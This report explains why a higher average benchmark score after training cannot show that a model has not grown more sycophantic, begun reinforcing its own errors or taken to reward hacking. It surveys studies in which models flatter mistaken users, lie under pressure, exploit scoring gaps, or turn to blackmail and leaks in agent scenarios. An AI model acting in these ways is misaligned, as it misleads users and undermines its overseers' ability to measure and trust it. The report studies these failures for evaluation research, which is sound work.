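# Why a better average score cannot rule out a specific alignment failure

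## The inference from a rising average to an absent fault

Developers of AI language models usually judge a training method by comparing a model's average score on a set of tests before and after training. If the average rises, they conclude that the method helps. Sometimes they or their readers also conclude that the method does not give the model a particular fault, such as flattering its users or repeating its own mistakes more often. This second conclusion does not follow, because the average can rise while the fault grows. The tests may never create the situation in which the fault appears, or may create it too rarely to affect the average much.

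People tend to confuse three claims. The *benefit claim* is that the method raises scores on average. The *no-increase claim* is that the method leaves fault X no more common than before. The *rarity claim* is that the trained model shows X seldom or never. A rising average is direct evidence only for the benefit claim. Supporting either of the others generally requires looking for X and counting it.

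### How developers train and score a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The result continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in stages known together as post-training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from curated pairs of instructions and responses. In preference alignment, it learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where a program rewards the model for each correct solution.

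During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. A researcher can give the same test to the checkpoints from before and after a training stage and attribute any difference in scores, apart from chance variation, to that stage.

The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of school math word problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer. Researchers call these downstream tasks, meaning tasks they test or use the trained model on, as distinct from its training objective. Each benchmark covers a narrow skill, so papers tend to report several and average the scores. An average used as the main measure of a model is a headline average.

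*ImproveAnyTask* (2026), which presents an automated system for post-training models, reports a typical rise in average score. After training, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B-Instruct, averaged 60.41% over five benchmarks from different domains of ability, 12.23 percentage points above its starting level. This is a large average gain, but it doesn't show whether all five scores improved, and it excludes any behaviour the benchmarks don't test.

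### Sycophancy and error reinforcement

A failure mode is a specific, describable way of behaving badly that appears under certain conditions. One example is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without offering a reason. This qualifies, while "unreliable" is too vague, because anyone can stage the objection and count how often the model gives way.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number and adds, "I'm fairly sure it is." The model agrees, even though 91 is 7 times 13 and the same model gives those factors when the user doesn't offer a guess. An ordinary mathematics benchmark asks the question without a guess, so the model earns full marks despite the fault. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the update was sycophantic.

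Researchers define sycophancy differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) defines it narrowly as abandoning a correct answer because the user pushed back, rather than because of new evidence. Other tests count agreement with a user's opinions, where there may be no correct answer to abandon. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Yang and colleagues ran several sycophancy tests on successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, the rate at which it dropped correct answers under objection fell from 50.9% to 45.7%. Over the same stages, the rate at which it sided with users' stated views on politics, philosophy and language research rose from 84.8% to 93.5%. Whether the later stages of post-training made Tülu 3 more sycophantic therefore depends on the definition, and a claim that a method "does not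 cause sycophancy" needs to specify which one it uses.

Error reinforcement is training that makes a model more likely to repeat, or more confident in, answers it already gets wrong. It is a particular worry for methods that train without an answer key. In one common design, the model attempts each question many times, and training treats its most frequent answer, the majority-vote label, as correct. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but in ten attempts the model answers 15 six times, 12 three times and 9 once. The label is 15, so training rewards the six wrong attempts and gives nothing to the three right ones. The model then answers 15 more often, and 15 wins the next vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

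The same procedure pushes the model towards the right answer wherever that answer is already the most frequent one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect as sharpening, in which training amplifies the model's existing preferences, helping when its confidence correlates with correctness and doing harm when it does not. Both effects can occur in one model. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) studied small models that learned arithmetic from their own output and often progressed to harder problems over successive rounds. But on the 19-digit addition examples that a model had got wrong and then trained on, its accuracy fell with further rounds.

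### What evidence each claim needs

To show that a method helps, a researcher needs scores from before and after on the same downstream tasks, using questions the model did not train on, with enough repetition to tell a gain from luck. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports that when its self-improvement method used majority-vote labels instead of true answers, results were slightly worse but still showed an average gain of 6.14%, and concludes that the method remains effective without labels. That is a fair conclusion from an average, but whether the method also reinforced some wrong answers is a separate question, and the paper draws no conclusion about it from this figure.

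Showing that the method does not increase X requires counting X itself under the same conditions, with and without the method. The test also has to be large enough, because a thirty-question test may show no difference even if the method substantially increases X.

A survey of evaluation failures, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), contains a comparison of the right form for another fault, reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score by exploiting gaps in the measure and does not do the intended task any better. One benchmark recorded exploits in 0.6% of cases for the model DeepSeek-V3 and in 13.9% for R1-Zero, a relative that had gone through reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive only, since it concerns a single model family under a single protocol. It also lists what a defensible report on reward hacking should state:

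- the unit of analysis
- whether the model had a chance to inspect the tests or the scoring code
- the number of independent runs
- the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit
- whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole

No headline average contains any of this.

The claim that X is rare concerns its absolute rate, so a comparison with an earlier checkpoint cannot settle it. That requires measuring the rate of X in the finished model, under conditions similar to actual use, with a test that would detect X if it were present. In SmolLM3, another model that Yang and colleagues examined, the rate of dropping correct answers when challenged was 53.4% after fine-tuning and 42.6% in the final version. The later stages reduced sycophancy on that test, but it was still far from rare. A fault can also become more frequent and remain rare, as when a method doubles its rate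 from one conversation in a million to two.

### Why the inference is tempting

Average scores are easy to produce because the benchmarks already exist, programs score most of them, and a research group can run the whole set overnight. A test for a specific fault takes more work to build. One of the three tests by Yang and colleagues measured how often models abandon correct answers. For this test, they drew 500 questions from each of two datasets, used one language model to write objections at four levels of force and another to judge the replies, and filtered out incoherent ones.

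Averages also let readers compare papers that use the same benchmarks, and they vary less than single scores. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) averages accuracy over three sets of unseen questions, with 32 attempts at each question, to reduce variance. This is good practice for establishing a benefit.

General scores are often the only figures a reader has. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on what users wrote next in about 14,000 real conversations. Because the method learns from users' reactions, sycophancy is an obvious concern. Qwen3-8B improved on all five scores in their main comparison, which cover general helpfulness, instruction following, mathematics and coding, creative writing and knowledge. None of the five measures sycophancy. The researchers do not claim that it is absent, and they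 warn in their discussion that learning from follow-up messages may reward misleading answers. But in the abstract they describe improvement "without regressing other capabilities", and a hurried reader could easily take that as reassurance about sycophancy, which the experiments did not address.

The inference also has some merit, because some faults do lower averages. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a reward model, a second model that scores responses as a stand-in for human preference. The reward score kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks eventually declined. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which majority-vote training reinforced a small model's errors until it answered "1" to almost every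 question. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, a drop that any average of accuracy would reveal.

For some faults, the average is the proper test. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) defines model collapse as a fall in performance on unseen data, so a steady score on such data shows that collapse, in this sense, has not happened. Sycophancy and error reinforcement are not defined by a fall in performance. A model can have either fault on a minority of questions, or only when a user says something wrong first, and lose little or nothing on a general benchmark.

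### The inference in published papers

Two papers from 2025 make similar, though not identical, arguments about reward hacking. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to select the best of a language model's responses, then trained the language model to prefer them. To check for reward hacking, they ran four general benchmarks, reasoning that a decline would signal that the model had over-optimised the reward. Under the heading "No Sign of Reward Hacking", they reported "no consistent evidence" of it, called performance "largely stable", and concluded that the gains in reward "are not driven by reward-hacking behaviors".

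The first of those statements is careful, but the conclusion is stronger than the scores allow. Between the baseline and the version with two rounds of improved responses, all four benchmarks fell: MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 64.0% to 61.6%, TruthfulQA from 58.9% to 57.1%, GSM8K from 80.5% to 77.0%, and IFEval from 76.2% to 68.6%. The paper's commentary does not mention the IFEval drop, which is a warning by the paper's own criterion. Stable scores would not have proved the conclusion either, because a model that had learned to pad its answers in a way the reward model scores highly could still do well on multiple-choice questions about history or physics. This is only a side check in an appendix, and the paper mainly presents a theory of how the choice of training responses affects learning.

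The other paper, the *Step-GUI Technical Report* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes an agent that operates phone and computer applications from what appears on the screen. Its rewards rise smoothly during reinforcement learning, both in total and for each type of task, and the report states that the match between these curves and a judging model's scores "confirms the policy improves genuine capabilities while avoiding reward hacking". The averages here are training rewards, not downstream scores, which makes the argument weaker, because reward hacking would also make them rise. The agreement between the judge and the more objective measures is some evidence against reward hacking, since an exploit would have to satisfy both, and the report states that the judge's scores align well with human annotation. Still, the curves do not show how often the agent took an unintended shortcut,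 and finding out would require inspecting its runs.

*MILES* (2026) uses a stronger design to study a question close to error reinforcement. The method builds a memory of reasoning steps from a model's confident answers, some of which are wrong. To test whether the wrong answers do harm, the researchers trained one version on all the confident answers and another on only the truly correct ones, then compared them on the 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The two performed about equally, which the paper takes as an indication that confident errors "do not adversely affect the learned memory". Removing the suspected cause while keeping everything else fixed is much better than pointing to a general gain, but the comparison still measures overall performance on a small set of contest problems, where harm to one or two questions would be hard to tell from noise.

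*A-RSI* (2026) treats a higher average score and the absence of reward hacking as separate claims. Its method, in which a model that handles both images and text improves itself on tasks it generates, raised the average over eleven benchmarks by 4.08 points. To test whether the reward could be fooled, the researchers scored constructed responses to 1,000 generated tasks whose answers they had checked independently. They found a weakness in the parser, the code that extracts the answer from a response, but said this did not establish that the trained model exploited it widely.

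## What an average leaves undetermined

An average score combines questions on which a fault can show with questions on which it cannot. Let *p* be the share of test items that can show it. For sycophancy, these might be the items in which a user states a false belief. If the test has the same items before and after training, the definition of an average gives:

overall change = *p* × (change on items that can show the fault) + (1 − *p*) × (change on the rest)

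A developer who reports only the overall change leaves the reader with one equation and up to three unknowns.

Suppose that 2% of the items contain a user's false belief. Training lowers accuracy on those items from 80% to 40% and raises accuracy elsewhere from 70% to 74%. The overall score starts at 0.02 × 80 + 0.98 × 70 = 70.2% and ends at 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 74 = 73.3%. The average rises by 3.1 points even though accuracy with mistaken users halves, because the drop on those items subtracts only 0.8 points while the improvement elsewhere adds 3.9.

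The same rise is consistent with almost any behaviour towards mistaken users. To produce the same total, the other items would have needed to gain 2.8 points if accuracy on the false-belief items had risen to 100%, and 4.8 points if it had fallen to zero. A reader who doesn't know how much the other items gained can't tell whether the model always corrects its users or never does.

The value of *p* depends on which questions people happened to write, and it may not match how often a situation arises in use or how much harm the fault does there. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) sorted the content of ten benchmarks into concepts, using features extracted from inside Llama 3.1 8B. Coverage was so uneven that a few concepts dominated average performance. English Premier League football was among the ten best-covered concepts, while many of the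 least-covered ones were about an AI's reflection on itself.

### Faults that the test never provokes

If no item can show the fault, *p* is zero and the first term disappears. The overall change then equals the change on the other items, however badly the model behaves in situations the test omits. Adding more questions of the same sort makes the average more precise but reveals nothing more about the fault.

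Even very large collections of tests have gaps like this. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used a language model to classify the 194,955 questions in six major evaluation suites by the risks that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Many of the questions tested a few behavioural tendencies, but almost none tested critical capabilities.

A model working as an agent on a long task must periodically condense its earlier instructions and messages into a summary, which may omit a safety instruction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that none of the 40 core benchmarks in its review tests for this. A developer could therefore report a perfect average over all 40 without any evidence that the model's summaries keep its safety instructions.

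*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls such a gap incidental if a suitable measurement is possible but nobody has deployed it, and structural if no available signal would reveal the failure. Most of the gaps in this report are incidental, since anyone can write a test in which the user is wrong. Bajaj also cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell 6.5-fold. The accuracy score didn't reflect this drop because accuracy doesn't measure diversity.

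### When an average does limit the fault

Solving the same equation for the affected items gives:

change on affected items = (overall change − (1 − *p*) × change on the rest) ÷ *p*

A limit on how much the unaffected items can have gained also limits how much the affected items can have lost. Suppose half the items can show the fault, the overall gain is 3 points, and the unaffected half gained at most 10. The unaffected half then contributed at most 5 points to the average, so the affected half subtracted at most 2. Accuracy on the affected half therefore fell by at most 4 points, which would rule out a large increase in sycophancy.

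The limit loosens quickly as *p* shrinks. With the same overall gain of 3 points and the same maximum of 10 for the rest, it works out as follows:

| Share of items that can show the fault | Largest possible fall in accuracy on those items |
|---|---|
| 70% | none |
| 50% | 4 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 10% | 60 points |
| 2% | no limit |

If the affected items make up 2% of the test, the formula allows their accuracy to fall by 340 points, so the average rules out no drop in their accuracy. If their accuracy started at 80%, the average rules out some drops only when these items make up more than about 8% of the test.

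The maximum gain of 10 points on the other items also needs a justification. If accuracy on those items started at 70%, it could have risen by as much as 30 points, and with half the items affected, the possible fall on the affected items grows from 4 points to 24. Setting a tighter maximum requires knowing how the other items changed, and a researcher who has item-by-item results can score the affected items directly. The bound is therefore mostly useful to readers of published papers, who often have only the totals.

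The bound works best for faults that affect nearly every item, such as the collapse into answering "1" to almost every question, where *p* was close to 1. It also applies only if the fault lowers the score. If people or a judging model score answers by preference, flattery may earn higher marks, and the score on the affected items can rise as the fault gets worse.

### Gains and losses on individual questions

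Even a separate score for the affected items is a net figure. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the change in accuracy as 100 × (*G* − *L*) ÷ *N*, where *G* is the number of wrong answers that became right, *L* the number of right answers that became wrong, and *N* the number of questions. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before training and 730 after. It may have gained 30 and lost none, or gained 300 and lost 270, which would be 39% of everything it used to get right. Both cases produce the same two accuracy figures, so the paper separately reports the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps.

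Averaging over training runs can also hide losses. Suppose one run lowers a model's coding score by 6 points and leaves its writing score unchanged, while a second run lowers writing by 6 points and leaves coding unchanged. Each score falls by only 3 points on average, although both runs produced a model with a 6-point loss. For this reason, *Self-Preservation in Language Models* finds the worst change within each run before averaging.

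In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured the losses that averages hide by counting both gains and losses for almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. They object to plain averages because knowing one US president doesn't compensate for forgetting another.

Some changes are due to luck, since a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test will sometimes be right before training and wrong after. Harmon and colleagues subtract the number of changes expected from guessing. On a four-option test with 70% accuracy both times, their formula gives 3% of questions in each direction. After this correction, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research on repeated retraining had suggested. Instruction tuning and reasoning training brought larger losses in culture and general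 knowledge, and sizeable gains in mathematics and logic. The arithmetic maximum is therefore a poor estimate of the usual loss, but real losses do occur, and they are larger in some areas than in others.

Specific failures may also fall outside what most benchmarks cover. *CapTrack* (2026) followed models through post-training for legal and medical use. The models' underlying competence declined moderately on average, but the strongest effects were on robustness and on default behaviour, such as when a model refuses and how much of a request it answers. A developer who tests mainly knowledge would miss most of these effects.

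A model can also keep losing the ability to solve particular problems after its average score has levelled off. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. The researchers also rechecked training problems that the model had earlier solved on every attempt. In 269 of 1,275 rechecks (21%), some attempts failed.

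*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports even higher figures. Depending on the model, between 6.4% and 56.1% of benchmark questions got a correct answer at one of eight checkpoints but a wrong one at the end of training. Part of this is probably luck, because eight tries at a hard question will occasionally produce a right answer regardless of training.

Even a count of individual changes can miss error reinforcement. In the earlier example, the model gave the wrong answer 15 in six attempts and the correct answer 12 in three. Training might push it to answer 15 every time. A test that scores only the most frequent answer would mark the question wrong both before and after training, and so record no change. A test that scores every attempt would show the model's accuracy on the question dropping from 30% to zero.

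### How much a gain should change one's mind

A rising average can still be some evidence that a fault is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the gain if the fault is present divided by the probability of seeing it if the fault is absent. If the ratio is close to 1, the gain should barely change anyone's opinion about whether the fault is present.

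Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a training method has made a model sycophantic. The researcher expects the average to rise with probability 0.85 if it has and 0.90 if it has not. The numbers are invented, but they suit the earlier example, where the fault took only 0.8 of a point off a gain of 3.9. When the average does rise, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.30 × 0.85) ÷ (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.255 ÷ 0.885 ≈ 29%

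The gain has lowered the researcher's estimate by about one percentage point.

Now suppose the researcher runs a targeted test, built to create the conditions for sycophancy and count it. A sycophantic model passes with probability 0.10, and a model without the fault passes with probability 0.95. After a pass, the probability of the fault is

(0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.030 ÷ 0.695 ≈ 4%

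After a failure it would be 89%. A real test has to earn figures like 0.10 and 0.95, partly through its number of trials.

On these numbers, it would take about 40 gains to provide as much evidence as one good test, and each gain would have to be independent evidence. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks are far from independent, because whatever raises one tends to raise the others.

The ratio is very different for other faults. A model that answers "1" to everything has almost no chance of a higher accuracy score, so a gain practically rules that failure out. If flattery raises the score, a gain should make the researcher slightly more suspicious of flattery. This could happen on LMArena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the one they prefer.

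### Whether ability and good behaviour rise together

Defenders of the average can reply that 0.85 and 0.90 are too close together. Perhaps whatever makes a model better at science and mathematics also makes it more honest and less inclined to flatter. The average could then serve as a proxy for the fault even when no test item can show it. This is the best argument for the inference, and researchers can check it by scoring many models on both ability and behaviour.

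Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for 26 chat models. They reduced the results of 12 ability benchmarks to one capability score, the weighted combination that captured most of the variation between models. They then computed its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. A correlation of +1 means that the more capable model is always the safer one, and −1 means the reverse. Some of their results, rounded, were:

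| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives good answers in conversation | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike | +0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts meant to bypass its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoids unethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
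| Sycophancy | doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues worried about developers presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. The high correlations support the proxy argument, but they mostly come from tests of what a model knows or how useful its answers are. On two tests of how a model tends to behave, MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy, the more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction between knowledge and tendencies, but warn against relying on it without measuring.

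The choice of score can also create a correlation. *Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Ren and colleagues measured it in two ways on MMLU. The correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for the Brier score and 0.20 for root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score contains a term that shrinks when the model is highly accurate, so it partly measures accuracy. A better Brier score therefore wouldn't rule out error reinforcement, which can consist of growing confidence in wrong answers.

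#### Honesty, reward hacking and harmful actions

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Each model answers once in a situation that rewards lying, then again about the same fact without that pressure, and conflicting answers count as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (correlation +0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

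For harmful actions by agents, the link between overall ratings and safety is weak or unstable. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' LMArena ratings and their safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated near the top, was among the most vulnerable models, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, did much better.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) built a capability score from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across about 20 models, the score's correlation was +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. With about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail or leaks and +0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, but the uncertainty is large enough that there may be no real change in either.

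These shifts are a reason to be cautious about every small comparison of this kind. Wang and colleagues at first saw a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The proxy works better for reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden tests of the same program, and used the gap to measure reward hacking. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores did little to distinguish them.

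The results in *EvilGenie* (2025) are more mixed. Reward hacking fell with ability among Anthropic's reasoning models, while o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more on ambiguous problems. There were only nine ambiguous problems, so the evidence from them is limited. *EvilGenie* also notes that better models may instead hack on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

#### Sycophancy

In the 2024 data, the more capable models were more sycophantic. Later results depend on the models and the test. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises one earlier study that found sycophancy grows with model size and another, covering 17 models, that found size and training for reasoning strengthen resistance to it.

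The proxy partly works for medical questions. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested sycophancy in models of different sizes from two families, adjusting for models that change their answers erratically. In the Qwen 3 family, sycophancy fell clearly as size increased from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3, whose 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions remained more sycophantic than Qwen models of similar size.

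*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared each model across six languages and generally found more sycophancy in the languages where the model was more accurate. For Qwen on MMLU, the rank correlation between accuracy and sycophancy was 0.88. Each correlation is based on only six points, but the direction was the same for every model.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave two models 100 hard mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 got 76% right and followed the wrong hint in eight cases. The much weaker GPT-3.5 got 43% right and never followed it. The paper's explanation is that constructing an argument for a wrong answer takes some skill. GPT-3.5 did follow wrong hints on easier problems, in 24–32% of cases, so its results on the hard ones did not show that it resists wrong hints in general.

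*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted sycophancy against model release date and found a small, statistically insignificant increase since 2024, although ability scores rose steeply over that period. Sycophancy also remains common in highly capable models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

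#### A general factor of good behaviour

The best evidence for the proxy argument comes from Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, deception and acceptance of correction. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 60% of the variation. Across the 19 models rated on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability, this factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. Petrova and Burden suggest that a general alignment score might predict untested behaviour.

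A correlation of 0.72 is substantial, but ability still accounts for only about 52% of the variation in the general factor. Predictions from ability would have typical errors about 69% as large as those of predictions made without it. Individual behaviours also don't always follow the general factor. Self-preservation had a slightly negative relation to it, and the top-ranked model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 4.88 out of 5 on safety but 4.03 on robustness to adversarial prompts.

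Some of the correlation among behaviours may come from using one language model to judge all 37. Its scores agreed well with those of human raters, but a shared judge can still make separate behaviours look more closely related than they are. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, reports a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness, but does not treat it as independently verified because the same judge gave both scores at the same time.

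Petrova and Burden also point out that developers may apply similar training to many behaviours at once. A company that invests heavily in both ability and safety will then produce models that score well on everything, even if neither causes the other. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) offers some support for treating the two separately. It measured how well 14 models work out which task a user wants, and found that 39% of the variation between models was independent of their ability.

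Someone judging a training method usually compares two versions of one developer's model, so comparisons within one company are more relevant to them. The pattern is much weaker there. Wang and colleagues found average within-company correlations with capability of −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks, and the sign varied from company to company. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, and the largest single factor accounted for 28% of the variation. They read this as evidence of some shared structure, since it is more than chance would produce, but it is far too little for one test to stand in for another.

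Jagadeesh and colleagues also replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution, and compared the result with a model trained on the standard data for the same amount of computation. On 53 alignment tests, the new model scored 9.1 points higher on average and did better on 44. When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative tests improved significantly. So good behaviour spread from one area to others, but only when the training rewarded it directly. Even then, the new model did significantly worse on three of the 53 tests, which nobody could have learned from the average gain.

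## Training experiments in which sycophancy grew while headline scores held

Sycophancy can grow during training while scores on the usual benchmarks barely change. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports both measurements for the same five models, before and after training them to sound friendlier. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

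### The warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 message-reply pairs, from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in the style of a close, supportive friend while keeping every fact, and they checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. If the rewriting worked as intended, it changed the tone of the replies without adding falsehoods.

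The researchers measured warmth with a score that compares how likely a text is to follow "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its copy trained for two passes.

Both versions answered the same questions in free text: 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical examinations), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and on a sample it agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time.

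The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation (5.2 in the preprint) and 4.9 on TriviaQA. In a regression over the individual answers, the average rise was 7.4 points. This is substantial, given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

### Mistaken and unhappy users

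The test for sycophancy added a wrong belief to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these messages was 11.0 percentage points higher than the original models'. Across the same range of messages without a stated belief, it was still 7.6 points higher, so the remaining 3.4 points are a better estimate of how much more easily a user's mistake swayed the warm models.

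Ibrahim and colleagues also added remarks about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. Sadness did the most harm. It widened the gap between warm and original models to 11.9 points, while remarks expressing admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2. The preprint's figures, averaged here over the five models, show how sadness and false beliefs combine:

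| The user's message | Accuracy of original models | Accuracy of warm models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.3% | 74.6% |
| Question and false belief | 76.5% | 67.9% |
| Question and sadness | 80.7% | 69.4% |
| Question, sadness and false belief | 75.8% | 61.1% |

The original models lost about 5 points when the user stated a false belief, whether or not the user was sad. The warm models lost nearly 7 points when the user was neutral and more than 8 when the user was sad.

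The abstracts of both versions give the rise in errors as 10 to 30 points, although the average was 7.4. The preprint's appendix lists the change for each model under 18 kinds of message, ranging from 0.25 points (Llama-8B, question only) to 27.5 (Qwen-32B, a sad user with a false belief). Only about a third of the changes reach 10 points, nearly all from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, while GPT-4o's mostly lie between 2 and 8. The abstracts' range therefore describes the worse cases, and 7.4 is the better figure for an ordinary question. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write "up to 30% less accurate", which at least presents the figure as a maximum.

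### The scores that held

Ibrahim and colleagues ran three standard benchmarks on the same models: MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. The last column of the table shows the models' accuracy when users were sad and stated a false belief.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | AdvBench | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 81.7 → 82.9 | 86.3 → 86.4 | 99.0 → 98.7 | 76.8 → 49.3 |
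| Llama-70B | 83.4 → 83.3 | 89.3 → 88.9 | 95.4 → 93.5 | 71.9 → 61.7 |
| Llama-8B | 63.8 → 55.2 | 77.1 → 75.2 | 97.9 → 98.3 | 66.4 → 51.4 |
| Mistral-Small | 70.5 → 70.5 | 84.9 → 82.2 | 51.5 → 52.1 | 74.5 → 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 → 82.2 | 85.9 → 86.7 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 89.2 → 82.3 |

The only large drop on a standard benchmark was Llama-8B's 8.6 points on MMLU. GPT-4o lost 2.1 points on the same test, a small drop but more than sampling error would explain. The most striking case is Qwen-32B, whose accuracy with sad and mistaken users fell by more than a third while its MMLU score rose slightly and its GSM8K score stayed level.

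The standard scores mostly held but did not rise, so the experiment is mainly evidence that a steady average can hide growing sycophancy. TriviaQA, also a common benchmark, did fall. Averaged over the five models, a headline score made up of MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench drops by 1.0 point. With TriviaQA and TruthfulQA included, it drops by 3.3 points. A developer who tracked all five benchmarks would have had reason to investigate, but a fall on questions that don't include a user's opinion wouldn't have pointed specifically to sycophancy.

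The steady AdvBench scores may not carry over to other models. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied the same rewriting method to four smaller models, and two of them became easier to talk into answering harmful requests.

### What the control runs rule out

The warm models gave shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. But adjusting for length lowers the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points, so length explains very little of the rise.

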